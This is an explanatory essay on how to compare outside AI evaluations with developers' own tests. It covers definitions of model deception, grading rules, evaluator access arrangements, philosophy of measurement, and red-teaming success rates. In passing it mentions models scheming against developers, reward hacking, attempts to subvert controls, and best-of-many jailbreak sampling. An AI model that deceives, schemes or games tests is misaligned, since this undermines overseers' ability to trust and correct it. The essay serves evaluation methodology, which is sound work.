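# Comparing external AI evaluations with developers' own tests when their definitions differ

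## How a definition becomes a published score

An AI evaluation tests what a model can do and how it behaves. Developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google test their own frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems of their day. These tests are called *developer tests*. Developers usually report the results in a *system card*, a document released with the model that also describes its safeguards. An *external evaluation* is a test that another organization designs or runs.

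Governments run some of the external evaluations through bodies such as the United Kingdom's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the United States' Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Older documents call both by their original name, "AI Safety Institute". Independent groups and universities do much of the rest. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a non-profit in Berkeley, California, measures the length of tasks that models can complete on their own, among other things. Apollo Research looks for *scheming*, in which a model covertly works against its developers' intentions. Stephen Casper and three co-authors counted 449 reports by outside bodies between March 2023 and August 2026, containing 1,120 separate findings, for the Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*

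These findings appear in developers' system cards and in the evaluators' own publications. In its answers to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), OpenAI named the two government institutes, METR, Apollo Research and the firm Pattern Labs as testers, and wrote that it reports their findings in its system cards where it considers this possible and relevant. It had given them early checkpoints of its o3 model (copies saved partway through training) as well as the final launch candidates. Apollo Research's web page *Scheming research* lists its contributions to system cards, such as its July 2026 tests of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol for strategic deception, scheming and sabotage. METR's separately published *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covers AI agents in use inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI.

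A reader can therefore find two figures for how often the same model deceives, from testers who may never have agreed on a definition. OpenAI lets outside teams decide what to count. Its *Strengthening safety with external testing* describes their work as open-ended, with teams applying their own methods and making their own claims alongside the tests OpenAI runs under its safety framework.

### From a word to a number

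Suppose a team wants to know how often a model deceives its users. Deception is then the *target behaviour*, what the team wants to detect. The team and its readers probably agree on the clear cases. But a tester can't identify deception from the model's text alone, because whether the text deceives depends on what information the model had and perhaps on what it was trying to bring about. A property like this, which a tester has to infer from something else, is a *construct*.

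To make the inference, the team needs an *operational definition*, a rule for which observable outputs or actions count. A small change in this definition can change the result a lot. In an invented example, a team collects 100 transcripts, complete records of sessions in which a model does office work and reports back to a user. Under a false-statement rule, a transcript counts as deception if the model told the user anything false, and the team finds 30. Under a known-falsehood rule, the model must also have reasoned, in the working it wrote out before its answer, that the statement was false, and the team finds 8.

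Both counts come from the same model and the same transcripts. In the 22 cases that only the larger count includes, the model said something false, but its reasoning gives no sign that it noticed. Most of these may be slips, such as a misread spreadsheet or a wrong date. A few may be lies that left no trace in the written reasoning, and the known-falsehood rule will miss them. The count of 30 is more useful to an accountant who plans to rely on the model's reports, while someone worried about models working against their overseers needs the 8 and would find the larger count mostly irrelevant.

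The known-falsehood rule also requires access to the model's written reasoning (its *chain of thought*), which developers do not always show to outsiders. METR received the raw version for its Frontier Risk Report. An evaluator without this access may have to use the false-statement rule even if it would have preferred another definition. The apparent disagreement about what deception means would then be a result of limited access.

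To apply a rule, the team also needs *test cases*, the situations it puts before the model. Here, these are the office tasks, the documents and the user's questions. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic ran safety tests on each other's models, and VentureBeat's *OpenAI Anthropic cross tests expose jailbreak and misuse risks* quotes Anthropic as saying that designing such scenarios involves "an enormous number of degrees of freedom". Anthropic added that no single research team could explore them all.

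A model does office work through a *harness*, the set of prompts, tools, memory and control program around it. A model with a search tool and a long memory may behave quite differently from the same model without them. *Elicitation*, the effort testers make to bring out a capability or behaviour, is closely tied to the harness. In December 2024 Apollo Research tested six frontier models and found several of them capable of scheming when it strongly nudged them to pursue a goal. That nudge is a form of elicitation, and without it the figure would probably drop, even with the same definition of scheming.

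Then a *grader* applies the operational definition to each transcript. The grader may be a person, a program or another AI model, and some papers call it a judge.

The team must also choose how to turn its 100 verdicts into a single figure. Suppose the invented transcripts come from 20 scenarios, with five attempts at each. Under the known-falsehood rule, the model deceived in 8% of attempts. The team could instead report the share of scenarios in which the model deceived at least once. That share is 40% if the 8 cases fall in 8 different scenarios, but only 10% if they fall in two. A score's *estimand* is the exact quantity it is supposed to estimate, including the cases it covers and the way attempts are combined.

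In the last step, the team turns the result into a claim. "The model deceives users 8% of the time" is a much broader claim than "a grader found known falsehoods in 8 of these 100 transcripts", and the broader one is what appears in summaries and headlines. Whether the evidence supports it depends partly on how well the sample of cases represents real use, and partly on *construct validity*, the degree to which the test measures what the team says it measures.

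### Why two scores differ

If a developer publishes a deception score of 8% for a model and an outside evaluator publishes 30% for the same model, the gap could come from the definition, the test cases, the elicitation, or grader errors. Readers cannot tell which from the two percentages alone.

If the definitions differ, as in the example, the developer and the evaluator are measuring different things, so both figures can be correct and more testing will not make them agree. This is the only situation in which the two sides mean different things by "deception".

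An external evaluator and a developer could also share a definition but apply it to different test cases. A model has little reason to say anything false when it reports on work it has finished, but more when it has failed and must report to an impatient user. Each team's figure may then be accurate for its own cases, and neither is a general rate. The teams may also differ in elicitation. If one asks plainly and the other spends weeks on prompts that push the model towards the behaviour, the second will usually find more of it, but its result is closer to what the model can be brought to do than to what it does without that pressure.

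Unlike the other causes of disagreement, grader error means that at least one of the figures is wrong. It can be hard to detect because misses and false alarms can offset each other. For example, a grader might catch 80% of the real cases and wrongly flag 10% of everything else. Under the false-statement rule, it would catch 24 of the 30 real cases and wrongly flag 7 of the other 70 transcripts. Its total of 31 would be close to the true figure despite six misses and seven false alarms. Under the known-falsehood rule, the same grader would on average catch 6.4 of the 8 real cases and wrongly flag 9.2 of the other 92 transcripts. It would report about 16, twice the true figure. Wrong flags distort the score most when the behaviour is rare, as is much of what safety testers look for.

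The gap between two published scores usually has several of these causes at once, because teams working independently each choose their own rule, scenarios, harness and grader. Measuring how much of the gap comes from the definition requires keeping the other factors constant, for example by grading the same transcripts under both rules. The full conditions for comparing two scores are stricter than this.

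Published sources sometimes explain why two scores differ. In the system card for its model Haiku 5.5, Anthropic reported that its models were improving 1.7 times as fast as before. METR estimated 1.9 using Anthropic's own index of benchmark results. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) relays METR's explanation that it had included newer models that Anthropic had not yet released. On that account, the gap comes from the choice of models, not the definition. The gap is also small compared with the uncertainty in METR's estimate, which had a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

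A related disagreement between the same two organisations is much harder to resolve. Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold for research that AI has dramatically sped up. According to Ajeya Cotra's summary in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), overall capabilities progress must run at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, and AI must plausibly be the cause. In August 2026 Anthropic said that it did not believe its models had reached this threshold, according to 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from its models of 15 July was low, but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold.

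Some of the difference may come from the data, because METR worked with Anthropic's records until late October and saw results that did not exist in August. Some may come from definitions, since the policy's term is "overall capabilities", while the benchmark index covers tasks that are easy to check. The baseline matters too. METR acknowledges that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make any later speed-up look larger. METR discloses in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative, so outsiders cannot work out how much each factor contributes.

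### Evaluators inside the companies

Readers will face more of these pairs of findings from late 2026 on. In September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, pledged to embed independent evaluators, who would work inside the company with access close to an employee's, and Sam Altman promised the same for OpenAI. An embedded evaluator can examine the same internal models and test results as the company's staff, then publish a separate account. Readers of both accounts will need to know whether a disagreement is about what a model did or about what to call it. Developers have so far offered little public help with that. The Belfer Center team looked at 179 outside findings that met its criteria for significant risk, and for 154 of them (86%) it found no specific and proportionate response that the company had publicly tied to the finding. A company may have acted without saying so, and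 that would not show up in the public documents the team studied.

The pledges have so far produced rather different arrangements. On 15 October, in Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the company announced that it had begun to give a METR team employee-like access. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* has the terms: six METR staff use company hardware, offices and internal systems, though not customer data, legally privileged information or details of model architecture. Anthropic cannot veto their findings on risk. It can require narrow redactions, and METR can dispute these in public. Other evaluators have less freedom. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit that is reviewing one chapter of Anthropic's August risk report, needs approval before it publishes. (METR's November reports on research speed came out of an earlier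 arrangement. According to the Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, in a statement that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces, that work is separate from the embedding pledge.)

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed on 16 November with four groups: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Altman had spoken in September of "employee-like access", and several researchers think the new terms fall well short of it. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, says in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four seem to be allowed to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen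 the relationships over time. Transluce confirms in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its own access is not comparable to an employee's.

Control over publication has been the other point of dispute. Two unnamed people told Reuters, in a story carried by The Indian Express, that as late as 5 October both companies wanted strict editorial control over what embedded evaluators could publish. Anthropic said this did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not seeking approval rights over the full text of reports. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and leading AI executives signed in late September, commits the companies to independent evaluation but does not specify how to conduct it. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) includes a condition that companies allow and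 encourage evaluators to share how their conclusions differ from those of company employees.

Two of the OpenAI pilots concern definitions. Six people from Apollo Research will spend four months at the company. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) lists what they will examine, including whether tests can elicit a model's attempts to subvert its own alignment or the controls on it. For six weeks from early December, Transluce will review how well OpenAI's internal evaluations capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking (earning a high score by exploiting a flaw in the test instead of doing the task). Its staff will have raw chains of thought and many past transcripts, the material needed to grade the same cases under two rules. However, the agreement allows Transluce to publish results only for models that OpenAI has released. Its full findings, including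 those on internal models, will go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

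## Whether observation depends on theory

Grading the same transcripts under two rules makes sense only if both teams can agree on what the transcripts contain. Several philosophers of science have argued that observation is not neutral because it is *theory-laden*. An observation is theory-laden when its content, or the way the observer describes it, depends on concepts and beliefs the observer already had. If this is true of every grader's verdict, two testers with different ideas about deception might be unable to compare their results at all.

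### How theory enters an observation

In *The Aim and Structure of Physical Theory* (1906), the French physicist Pierre Duhem described a visitor to a laboratory who finds a physicist watching an iron bar with a mirror on it swing back and forth. The visitor asks what he is doing, and the physicist says he is measuring the electrical resistance of a coil. The visitor can see the bar as well as the physicist can, but would need to know a good deal of electrical theory to understand what it has to do with resistance. Duhem concluded that a physicist who reports a result is using the theories he accepts to interpret what he saw. He also warned, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Incommensurability of Scientific Theories*, that readers who don't know those theories may mistake a truth for a monstrous error.

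Norwood Russell Hanson went further in *Patterns of Discovery* (1958). He imagined the astronomers Tycho Brahe and Johannes Kepler watching the dawn together. Tycho thinks the sun moves around a fixed earth, and Kepler thinks the earth moves. The same light reaches their eyes, and Hanson allowed that in one sense they see the same thing. But in another sense, he thought, Tycho sees the sun climb while Kepler sees the horizon roll away beneath it. In 1962, Thomas Kuhn and Paul Feyerabend applied similar ideas to whole periods in the history of science.

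These writers were making at least three separate claims. Hanson's example mainly illustrates the claim that theory affects what people see. There is some evidence for this, much of it described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theory and Observation in Science* (2009). The psychologists Jerome Bruner and Leo Postman briefly showed people trick playing cards, such as a black four of hearts, and their subjects reported seeing an ordinary red one. From 1875 the physicist Arthur Worthington drew the splashes of falling drops as neatly symmetrical, but his photographs in 1894 showed that they were irregular. He then found that some of his old drawings showed lopsided splashes, which he had apparently dismissed as accidents.

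In both cases people eventually noticed the mistake. Bruner and Postman's subjects described the cards correctly after repeated exposures. Hans Pettersson's and Ernest Rutherford's laboratories disagreed about whether certain elements gave off particles under bombardment. Pettersson's assistants reported flashes on a screen, but Rutherford's team did not see them. Rutherford's colleague James Chadwick visited Pettersson's laboratory and, without telling the assistants, sometimes arranged the equipment so that no particles could reach the screen. The assistants went on reporting flashes at nearly the same rate, and both laboratories accepted that the data were worthless.

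Another claim, more prominent in Feyerabend, is that the meaning of the words in an observation report depends on the observer's theory. An Aristotelian and a Newtonian may both report that a ball fell down. The Aristotelian means that the ball's impetus pushed it towards its natural place, and the Newtonian means that gravity pulled it towards the earth's centre of mass. In a more ordinary example, a doctor looking at a feverish patient might report red spots, measles symptoms or a case of measles. Which of these she is entitled to report depends on her field's rule for applying the word "measles".

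Such rules can decide the outcome of a study. In research on low-risk births in the United States, studies that find home births less safe typically count deaths of infants and parents but not caesarean sections and episiotomies, which are relatively common in hospitals. People can agree about what happened at each birth and still disagree about whether home births are less safe.

Finally, measurements presuppose theories. A nurse who reads 38 °C from a thermometer and concludes that the patient has a fever relies on claims about how such thermometers respond to body heat. She may never have thought about these claims, but if they were false, her reading would not support her conclusion. In this sense, all observations are theory-laden, including those nobody has reason to doubt.

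### What this means for a transcript

The claim about perception is the least relevant to AI evaluations. Two graders who read "I have saved the file" in a transcript see the same words, whatever they think about deception. Expectations can still influence how a grader reads an ambiguous passage, and a grader who has been told that a model is suspected of scheming is in much the same position as Pettersson's assistants. A version of Chadwick's method would help, in which evaluators mix in transcripts from a model with no reason to deceive and don't tell the graders which are which.

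The claim about meaning applies directly to grading transcripts. A grader who labels a transcript "deceptive" is applying a rule, like the doctor who writes "measles", and a different rule could give a different verdict on the same transcript.

A score depends on assumptions, just as the thermometer reading does. Someone has to assume that the log is complete and that the tools did what the log records. The known-falsehood rule in the invented example counted a false statement only if the model had reasoned that it was false. Using that rule also requires assuming that the written reasoning is a fair guide to how the model arrived at its answer, an assumption researchers dispute.

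Presuppositions become a serious problem when they guarantee the result. Robert Millikan assumed that electric charge comes in fixed units when he designed his oil-drop experiment, but as James Woodward points out, the experiment could still have given him evidence against that assumption. In Elizabeth Anderson's example, by contrast, researchers who assume that divorce is bad for families may ask divorced people only about the harm it did them, and so can't discover any benefits. The false-statement rule has a similar limitation. It counts honest mistakes as well as lies, so a tester cannot cite the resulting 30% as evidence that the model lies rather than errs.

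An observation tests a theory better if the theories behind the observation are independent of the one being tested. Kosso (1998), in *Observation*, suggests that this independence can prevent circular reasoning even if all observation depends on some theory. For example, a file system's record of whether the model saved a file relies on many assumptions about computers but none about what counts as deception.

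### The argument for incomparability

Someone who is impressed by theory-ladenness might argue as follows:

1. Whether a record counts as an instance of some behaviour X depends on the tester's definition of X.
2. Two testers define X differently.
3. So their scores measure different things.
4. Scores of different things cannot be compared.

If all four premises were true, a developer's deception score and an outside evaluator's could neither confirm nor contradict each other. Premise 2 is often true, but the wording of the definitions doesn't reliably show when. Two teams may sort every transcript the same way under differently worded rules, or apply the same written rule differently. The other premises need more examination.

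Premise 1 is true, but it is a claim about classification and can be misread as a claim about the record itself. In 1988, James Bogen and James Woodward distinguished between *data*, the individual results that an experiment produces, and *phenomena*, the stable facts that scientists infer from them. For example, lead's melting point of about 327.5 °C is a phenomenon, while thermometer readings taken as lead melts are data, which vary with the equipment, the sample and the person taking them. When Bernard Katz recorded electrical activity in nerve fibres, his data also showed the effects of his teacher's heavy tread on the stairs outside. No theory of nerves could predict those effects, and none has to, because the theory is about the phenomenon.

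In an evaluation, the transcripts are the data, and the phenomenon is something like the model's tendency to deceive users under certain conditions. A grader's verdict is an intermediate step in inferring the phenomenon from the data. Testers with different definitions can agree about everything in the transcripts and still disagree about the verdicts.

Scientists have agreed on observations despite disagreeing much more deeply than AI developers and external evaluators do. Joseph Priestley thought that burning things release a substance called phlogiston. Antoine Lavoisier came to think that they combine with oxygen, which Priestley did not believe existed. Priestley taught Lavoisier a test for gases, in which the experimenter runs a sample into a tube of water, adds nitric oxide and notes how far the water level changes. Both men reported the same water levels, though Priestley took the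 change to show how much phlogiston the gas contained and Lavoisier took it to show how much free oxygen.

Two AI testers who define deception differently can usually still agree on what they observed. Suppose a model tells a user that a report includes all the year's sales, when the spreadsheet it used has no figures for March. Both testers can agree on what the model said, what the spreadsheet contained, and that the model's reasoning never mentions the gap. One tester counts this as deception under the false-statement rule, and the other, using the known-falsehood rule, does not. But either could apply the other's rule and reach the other's verdict, which would be impossible if their definitions had given them different data.

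Two grading rules can be applied to the same record only if it contains what both rules need. Kuhn imagined Galileo and an Aristotelian watching the same pendulum. The Aristotelian would record the stone's weight, its height and the time it took to come to rest, while Galileo would record the radius, the angle and the time per swing. Neither could do much with the other's measurements. Similarly, if an evaluator keeps only a model's final answers, nobody can later regrade them under a rule that refers to the model's reasoning.

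Fuller records can remain useful even after very large changes in theory. Geophysicists now use eclipse records that the Babylonians made for astrological predictions to study why the earth's days are getting longer. They can do this because they know enough about how the Babylonians made the records to separate the observations from the astrology. The philosopher Nora Boyd calls this kind of procedure "rewinding". Researchers use information about how someone processed a result to undo the processing, then redo it with their own assumptions.

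### Does agreement show that the data are neutral?

Jerry Fodor and Paul Churchland argued in the 1980s about how far agreement of this kind can go. Fodor's "Observation Reconsidered" (1984) emphasizes the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which two equal lines look unequal because the arrowheads at their ends point in different directions. A person can measure the lines, be certain they are equal, and still see one as longer. Fodor inferred that the perceptual system is largely unaffected by the rest of what a person believes. If so, people with different theories can make the same observations.

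Churchland replied in 1988 that perception is more flexible than this. For example, people who wear lenses that turn the world upside down learn to get about, and years of training change what a musician hears. He also argued that even if everyone's perception were sealed off in the way Fodor describes, everyone would have the same assumptions built in, so their observations would agree but be just as theory-laden.

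Comparing evaluations requires that competent readers can agree on what a log contains, whether or not Fodor is right about vision. Churchland's examples of trained perception give no reason to doubt that they can. His other objection is more relevant. Two graders with the same training, or two automated graders built from the same model, might read an ambiguous passage in the same way because they share a bias. Their agreement would make their scores easier to compare, but it would be weak evidence that they had read the passage correctly.

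### One quantity or many

So testers can share a record and classify it differently. According to Premise 3, their scores then measure different things. The best-known defence of something like this claim comes from Percy Bridgman, an American physicist who worked on extremely high pressures. He reached pressures nearly 100 times greater than anyone before him, where every existing gauge broke down. He had to invent new gauges, and it was not obvious that "pressure" still meant the same thing on each.

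In *The Logic of Modern Physics* (1927), Bridgman held that a concept is synonymous with the set of operations scientists use to measure it, a view that became known as *operationalism*. For example, people measure a room with a ruler but the distance to the moon by timing light. To Bridgman, these are strictly two concepts of length and should have two names. Where both methods can be used, they should give the same numbers within experimental error, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Operationalism* (2009), he regarded such agreement as merely a "practical justification for retaining the same name".

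This is very good as advice. Bridgman wanted physicists to specify every detail of their procedures because any of them might matter. He even wondered whether someone measuring a moving streetcar should jump on from behind with the measuring stick or let the car pick him up in front. Evaluators would benefit from similar caution when deciding how many attempts to give a model, or which tools.

As a theory of meaning, operationalism has implausible consequences. A new harness or grader is a new set of operations, so two evaluations that differed in either would strictly measure different things, even if they used the same definition. It would also follow that no procedure could measure something incorrectly. Even a broken thermometer would be accurate, because its own operation would define what it measured. Bridgman probably did not intend a universal theory of meaning, and few philosophers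 now accept one of this kind. A more common view today is that operational definitions are working rules, which scientists revise as they learn more about what they are trying to measure.

### How thermometers corrected one another

The history of temperature shows how such revision can work. The philosopher Hasok Chang reconstructs it in *Inventing Temperature* (2004), starting from a problem that looks insoluble. Nobody can observe temperature directly, so investigators infer it from something they can see, such as the height of a liquid in a tube. This requires knowing how the height varies with temperature, but they can't find that out by experiment unless they already have a way to measure temperature.

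The problem had practical consequences because thermometers filled with different liquids gave different readings. If mercury, alcohol and water thermometers are each marked 0 in freezing water and 100 in boiling water, and the scale is divided evenly in between, they agree at those two points but differ between them. In Chang's figures, when the mercury thermometer reads 50, the alcohol thermometer reads 44 and the water thermometer reads 26.

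A strict operationalist would say that these instruments measure mercury-temperature, alcohol-temperature and water-temperature, so there is no question of which is right. Investigators at the time thought that at most one could be right. They couldn't measure the true temperature independently, but they could still learn quite a lot.

The water thermometer was fairly easy to reject. Water contracts as it warms from freezing to about 4 °C, so over that range the thermometer falls while every other sign, including touch, indicates warming. Touch had been the original reason for trusting thermometers, but it too could be corrected. If someone puts one hand in hot water and the other in cold, then both in a lukewarm bowl, the water feels cool to the first hand and warm to the second. A thermometer gives one reading for the bowl, and people reasonably believe it.

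Choosing between the remaining liquids was harder. In the 1770s Jean-André De Luc mixed hot and cold water in known proportions, calculated what the temperature of the mixture should be, and found that mercury thermometers came closest to that figure. His calculation assumed that each degree of warming takes the same amount of heat, which critics had good reason to question. In the 1840s Victor Regnault found a test that needed much less theory. He reasoned that thermometers of a single type should at least agree with each other. Mercury thermometers made from different kinds of glass gave different readings at high temperatures, but air thermometers agreed closely even when he filled them with air at different densities. Regnault therefore preferred air, without claiming to know that it expands evenly with temperature.

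Later in the century William Thomson (Lord Kelvin) used the theory of heat engines to define an absolute temperature scale that didn't depend on any particular substance. He and James Joule then experimented on expanding gases to work out how far the air thermometer departed from this scale. The departures were small, but they meant that the air thermometer, which had been used to correct other thermometers, also needed correcting. Chang calls this kind of process *epistemic iteration*. Investigators start from a standard they can't fully justify and use it to build a better one, which they then use to correct the first.

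In the 1780s the potter Josiah Wedgwood wanted to measure the heat of his kilns, where mercury would have boiled. He used pieces of clay, which shrink when fired, and linked his clay scale to Fahrenheit through the expansion of a piece of silver. By his conversion silver melted at about 4,700 °F, but the accepted figure is now 1,763 °F. He had made the mistake Bridgman later warned against, extending a scale far beyond the range where he could check it. But the correction is hard to explain on Bridgman's theory. Other investigators used methods including the expansion of platinum and of air, and got much lower figures that roughly agreed with one another. They concluded that Wedgwood was wrong about how hot melting silver is, which only makes sense if clay and platinum are two fallible ways of measuring the same thing.

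Investigations of this kind can also show that there are two quantities instead of one. In the eighteenth century, Joseph Black noticed that melting ice absorbs a great deal of heat while the reading on a thermometer in it stays the same. Heat and temperature were different quantities, so better instruments would not have made their measurements agree.

So premise 3 does not follow from the first two. Different definitions sometimes pick out different things, but they may also be different ways of measuring the same thing, and comparing their wording will not always show which. It depends partly on what the testers want to know. A team interested in the accuracy of a model's reports and a team interested in its lies want to measure different quantities. But if both teams are interested in lies, and each uses the best rule its access allows, the false-statement and known-falsehood rules are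 more like mercury and alcohol thermometers. Both rules are fallible, and it makes sense to ask which measures lying more accurately and by how much.

The comparison with thermometers has limits. Investigators of temperature had freezing and boiling water as fixed points, and their better instruments usually agreed on which of two things was hotter. They eventually also had Kelvin's theory to explain what they were measuring. Evaluators of deception have no comparable theory. They may yet find, as Black did with heat, that one word covers several tendencies that do not rise and fall together.

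### Incommensurable but comparable

A defender of the argument could reply that investigators of temperature used their terms in the same way, while rival theorists sometimes don't. Kuhn and Feyerabend claimed this when they described successive scientific theories as *incommensurable*, which literally means having no common measure. The word comes from geometry, where no unit of length fits a whole number of times into both the side and the diagonal of a square. Even so, the diagonal is longer than the side, and we can calculate their ratio to any number of decimal places.

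Feyerabend called two theories incommensurable when they give their main terms such different meanings that no prediction of one can logically contradict, or follow from, a prediction of the other. Kuhn's early use of the word was broader. It covered differences in the concepts scientists use, the problems they think worth solving and even, in some sense, the world they work in. Many readers took this to mean that scientists on either side of a revolution cannot compare their theories at all. Shapere (1998), in *Incommensurability*, for example, takes the claim to mean that the Newtonian and Einsteinian concepts of mass are "too radically different to be compared at all". Sankey (2006), in *Incommensurability*, defines the term more cautiously as "incomparability, or limited comparability".

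Kuhn spent much of the rest of his career rejecting the stronger reading. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he repeatedly insisted that theories can be incommensurable and still comparable. Feyerabend also thought that scientists could test incommensurable theories against each other. His main example was Brownian motion, the random jittering of tiny particles in a liquid. Einstein predicted its statistical pattern from the theory that heat is the motion of molecules, and experiments confirmed the prediction. The older theory of heat could not explain the pattern. Feyerabend considered this a good reason to prefer the newer theory, even though the two theories did not state any predictions in a common vocabulary.

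By the time he wrote *The Road Since Structure* (1990), Kuhn had come to see incommensurability as a local failure of translation. It affects *kind terms*, words such as "dog", "gold" or "planet" that sort things into kinds. Kuhn thought that within one vocabulary, two kinds can overlap only if one is a subdivision of the other. Spaniels are dogs, for example, but no dog is a cat. Translation fails when two communities sort the same things into kinds that overlap without either containing the other. Ptolemy counted the sun as a planet but not the earth, while Copernicus counted the earth but not the sun. A Copernican who says that planets go round the sun is therefore not simply denying what Ptolemy said, because the two use "planet" for different sets of objects.

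Kuhn borrowed a simpler example from the linguist John Lyons. No French sentence is true in exactly the same situations as "the cat sat on the mat", because French classifies floor coverings differently and a speaker has to choose between *tapis*, *paillasson* and other words. An English speaker can still learn French and describe any particular cat on any particular mat. Kuhn called such speakers "bilinguals, not translators", and said they must always remember which community they are talking to.

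Most disagreements about AI evaluations do not meet even this local standard. Everything that counts as deception under the known-falsehood rule also counts under the false-statement rule, so the narrower category is a subdivision of the broader one. Other pairs of rules overlap without either containing the other. One rule might count all false statements, and another might count all attempts to mislead, including those that use only true statements. But a tester can write out both of these rules in ordinary English and apply both to the same transcript. Readers, like bilingual speakers, must still keep track of which rule is in use. If a model's "deception rate" has fallen since the last report, they need to know whether the rule changed.

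Donald Davidson doubted that the idea of untranslatable conceptual schemes made sense. In "On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme" (1974), he pointed out that Kuhn uses modern English to explain what scientists thought before a revolution. If we could make no sense of what a group was saying, he argued, we would have no grounds for believing that they had different concepts, or even that they were speaking a language. He thought that partial failures of translation don't support the idea either. To interpret anyone, we have to assume that they agree with us about a great deal. When they then say something strange, we can suppose that they have an odd belief or that they use a word unusually, and there may be no sharp line between the two.

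Kuhn answered by separating translation from interpretation. In *Commensurability, Comparability, Communicability* (1983), he restates the claim he and Feyerabend had made, that the terms of one theory cannot all be defined in the vocabulary of the other. But he holds that a historian can interpret an old theory in a later language without being able to translate it. Davidson's argument seems strong against the idea that two theories could be wholly closed to each other, but much weaker against Kuhn's later, local claim. That later claim doesn't help show that two evaluations are incomparable, since it allows each side to learn exactly what the other means.

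In his essay, Davidson also imagines watching a ketch sail past with a friend who calls it a handsome yawl. (Both are two-masted sailing boats, and the difference is mainly in where the smaller mast stands.) The friend may have misjudged the position of the mast, but if he has good eyesight and a clear view, he more likely uses the word "yawl" differently. His remarks about other boats would help show which. Similarly, if a developer marks a transcript "honest" and an evaluator marks it "deceptive", that one transcript does not show whether they disagree about what the model did or about what the words mean. Their verdicts on a few dozen other transcripts, with reasons, probably would.

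Premise 4 has not yet been refuted. Even if two testers understand each other's definitions perfectly and have good reason to think that their scores measure different things, one score may still be informative about the other. The weight of a bucket of water is no guide to its temperature. The pressure and temperature of a gas in a sealed container are also different quantities, but anyone who knows how they are related can calculate one from the other. Philosophical arguments about meaning can't settle which of these cases two deception scores resemble, because that is a question about measurement.

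## When two scores can be compared

Whether two scores can be compared depends on what each one estimates, and how well. Premise 4, that scores of different things cannot be compared, may therefore hold for some pairs of scores and not others. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) examines this question for the *attack success rate*, which testers report after *red teaming*, or deliberately trying to make a model misbehave. The rate is nominally the share of attempts that succeeded, and readers use it to judge which model is safer or which attack method is more effective. The paper argues that published rates often can't support either conclusion. Most of its reasoning also applies to rates of deception and other behaviours.

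### Two conditions

In an imaginary medical trial, 65% of patients on a new treatment are alive after three years, compared with 40% of those on the standard one. If the trial is large and fair, this is good evidence that the new treatment keeps more people alive. But if the researchers had counted survivors after two years for the new treatment and after three for the standard one, the new treatment would look better even if it had no effect, because more people survive two years than three. Enrolling more patients wouldn't correct this.

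A comparison of two scores is meaningful when it meets two conditions described by Chouldechova and colleagues. The first is *conceptual coherence*, which means that the two estimands are worth comparing for the claim someone wants to make. Mixing two-year and three-year survival breaks this condition. The second is *measurement validity*, which means that each score is a good estimate of its own estimand. A hospital's survival score would fail this condition if the hospital recorded patients who had moved away as dead.

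Whether a comparison makes sense depends on the claim it is used to support. For example, three-year survival is a reasonable basis for saying which treatment keeps more people alive, but a weak one for saying which is better overall, since that also depends on side effects and cost.

Neither condition requires identical procedures. A tester who wants to compare toxic speech in English and French needs one definition, but different test cases and probably different graders. Identical procedures also don't guarantee that scores are comparable. If a developer has trained its latest model on a benchmark's questions, that model's score isn't comparable with its predecessor's, even though the test was the same.

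### How repeated attempts change the estimand

Testers can break the first condition without noticing by giving one side more attempts. Yangsibo Huang and colleagues reported a success rate of 0.89 for their own method of attacking a version of Llama 2, an open model from Meta, and 0.31 for an older method. But they drew 392 responses to each harmful request with their own method and kept the one that looked most successful, while they drew only one response with the older method.

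If each attempt independently succeeds with probability *p*, all *K* attempts fail with probability (1 − *p*)^*K*. At least one therefore succeeds with probability

1 − (1 − *p*)^*K*.

If a request has a 1% chance of success per attempt, the chance of at least one success in 392 attempts is 1 − 0.99^392, or about 98%. So even if the two methods had the same 1% chance per attempt on a request, it would almost certainly count as a success for the method with 392 attempts and a failure for the other. The newer method may still be better, but the scores of 0.89 and 0.31 don't show that it is.

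Extra attempts may explain much of the apparent benefit of other methods too. Junjie Chu and colleagues compared 17 methods, each given about 50 tries per request, with a baseline of plain harmful requests tried once each. On the smallest Llama 2 model, the baseline scored 0.31 and the best method scored 0.88. When Chouldechova and colleagues drew 50 responses to each plain request, they got 0.83. They used a different grader and settings that made the model's answers more varied, so 0.83 and 0.88 aren't strictly comparable either. Still, repetition could account for most of the gap between 0.31 and 0.88.

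Changing the number of attempts can reverse a ranking. In a hypothetical test with 100 tasks, a predictable model misbehaves every time on 25 tasks and never on the rest, while an erratic model has a 20% chance of misbehaving on each attempt at any task. Per attempt, the predictable model is worse, at 25% against 20%. But over 20 attempts at each task, it misbehaves at least once on only 25% of tasks, while the erratic model does so on about 99%. Both comparisons are correct, but the rate per attempt matters more to someone who will use the model once, and the rate over many attempts matters more to a company that will run it on the same task every day.

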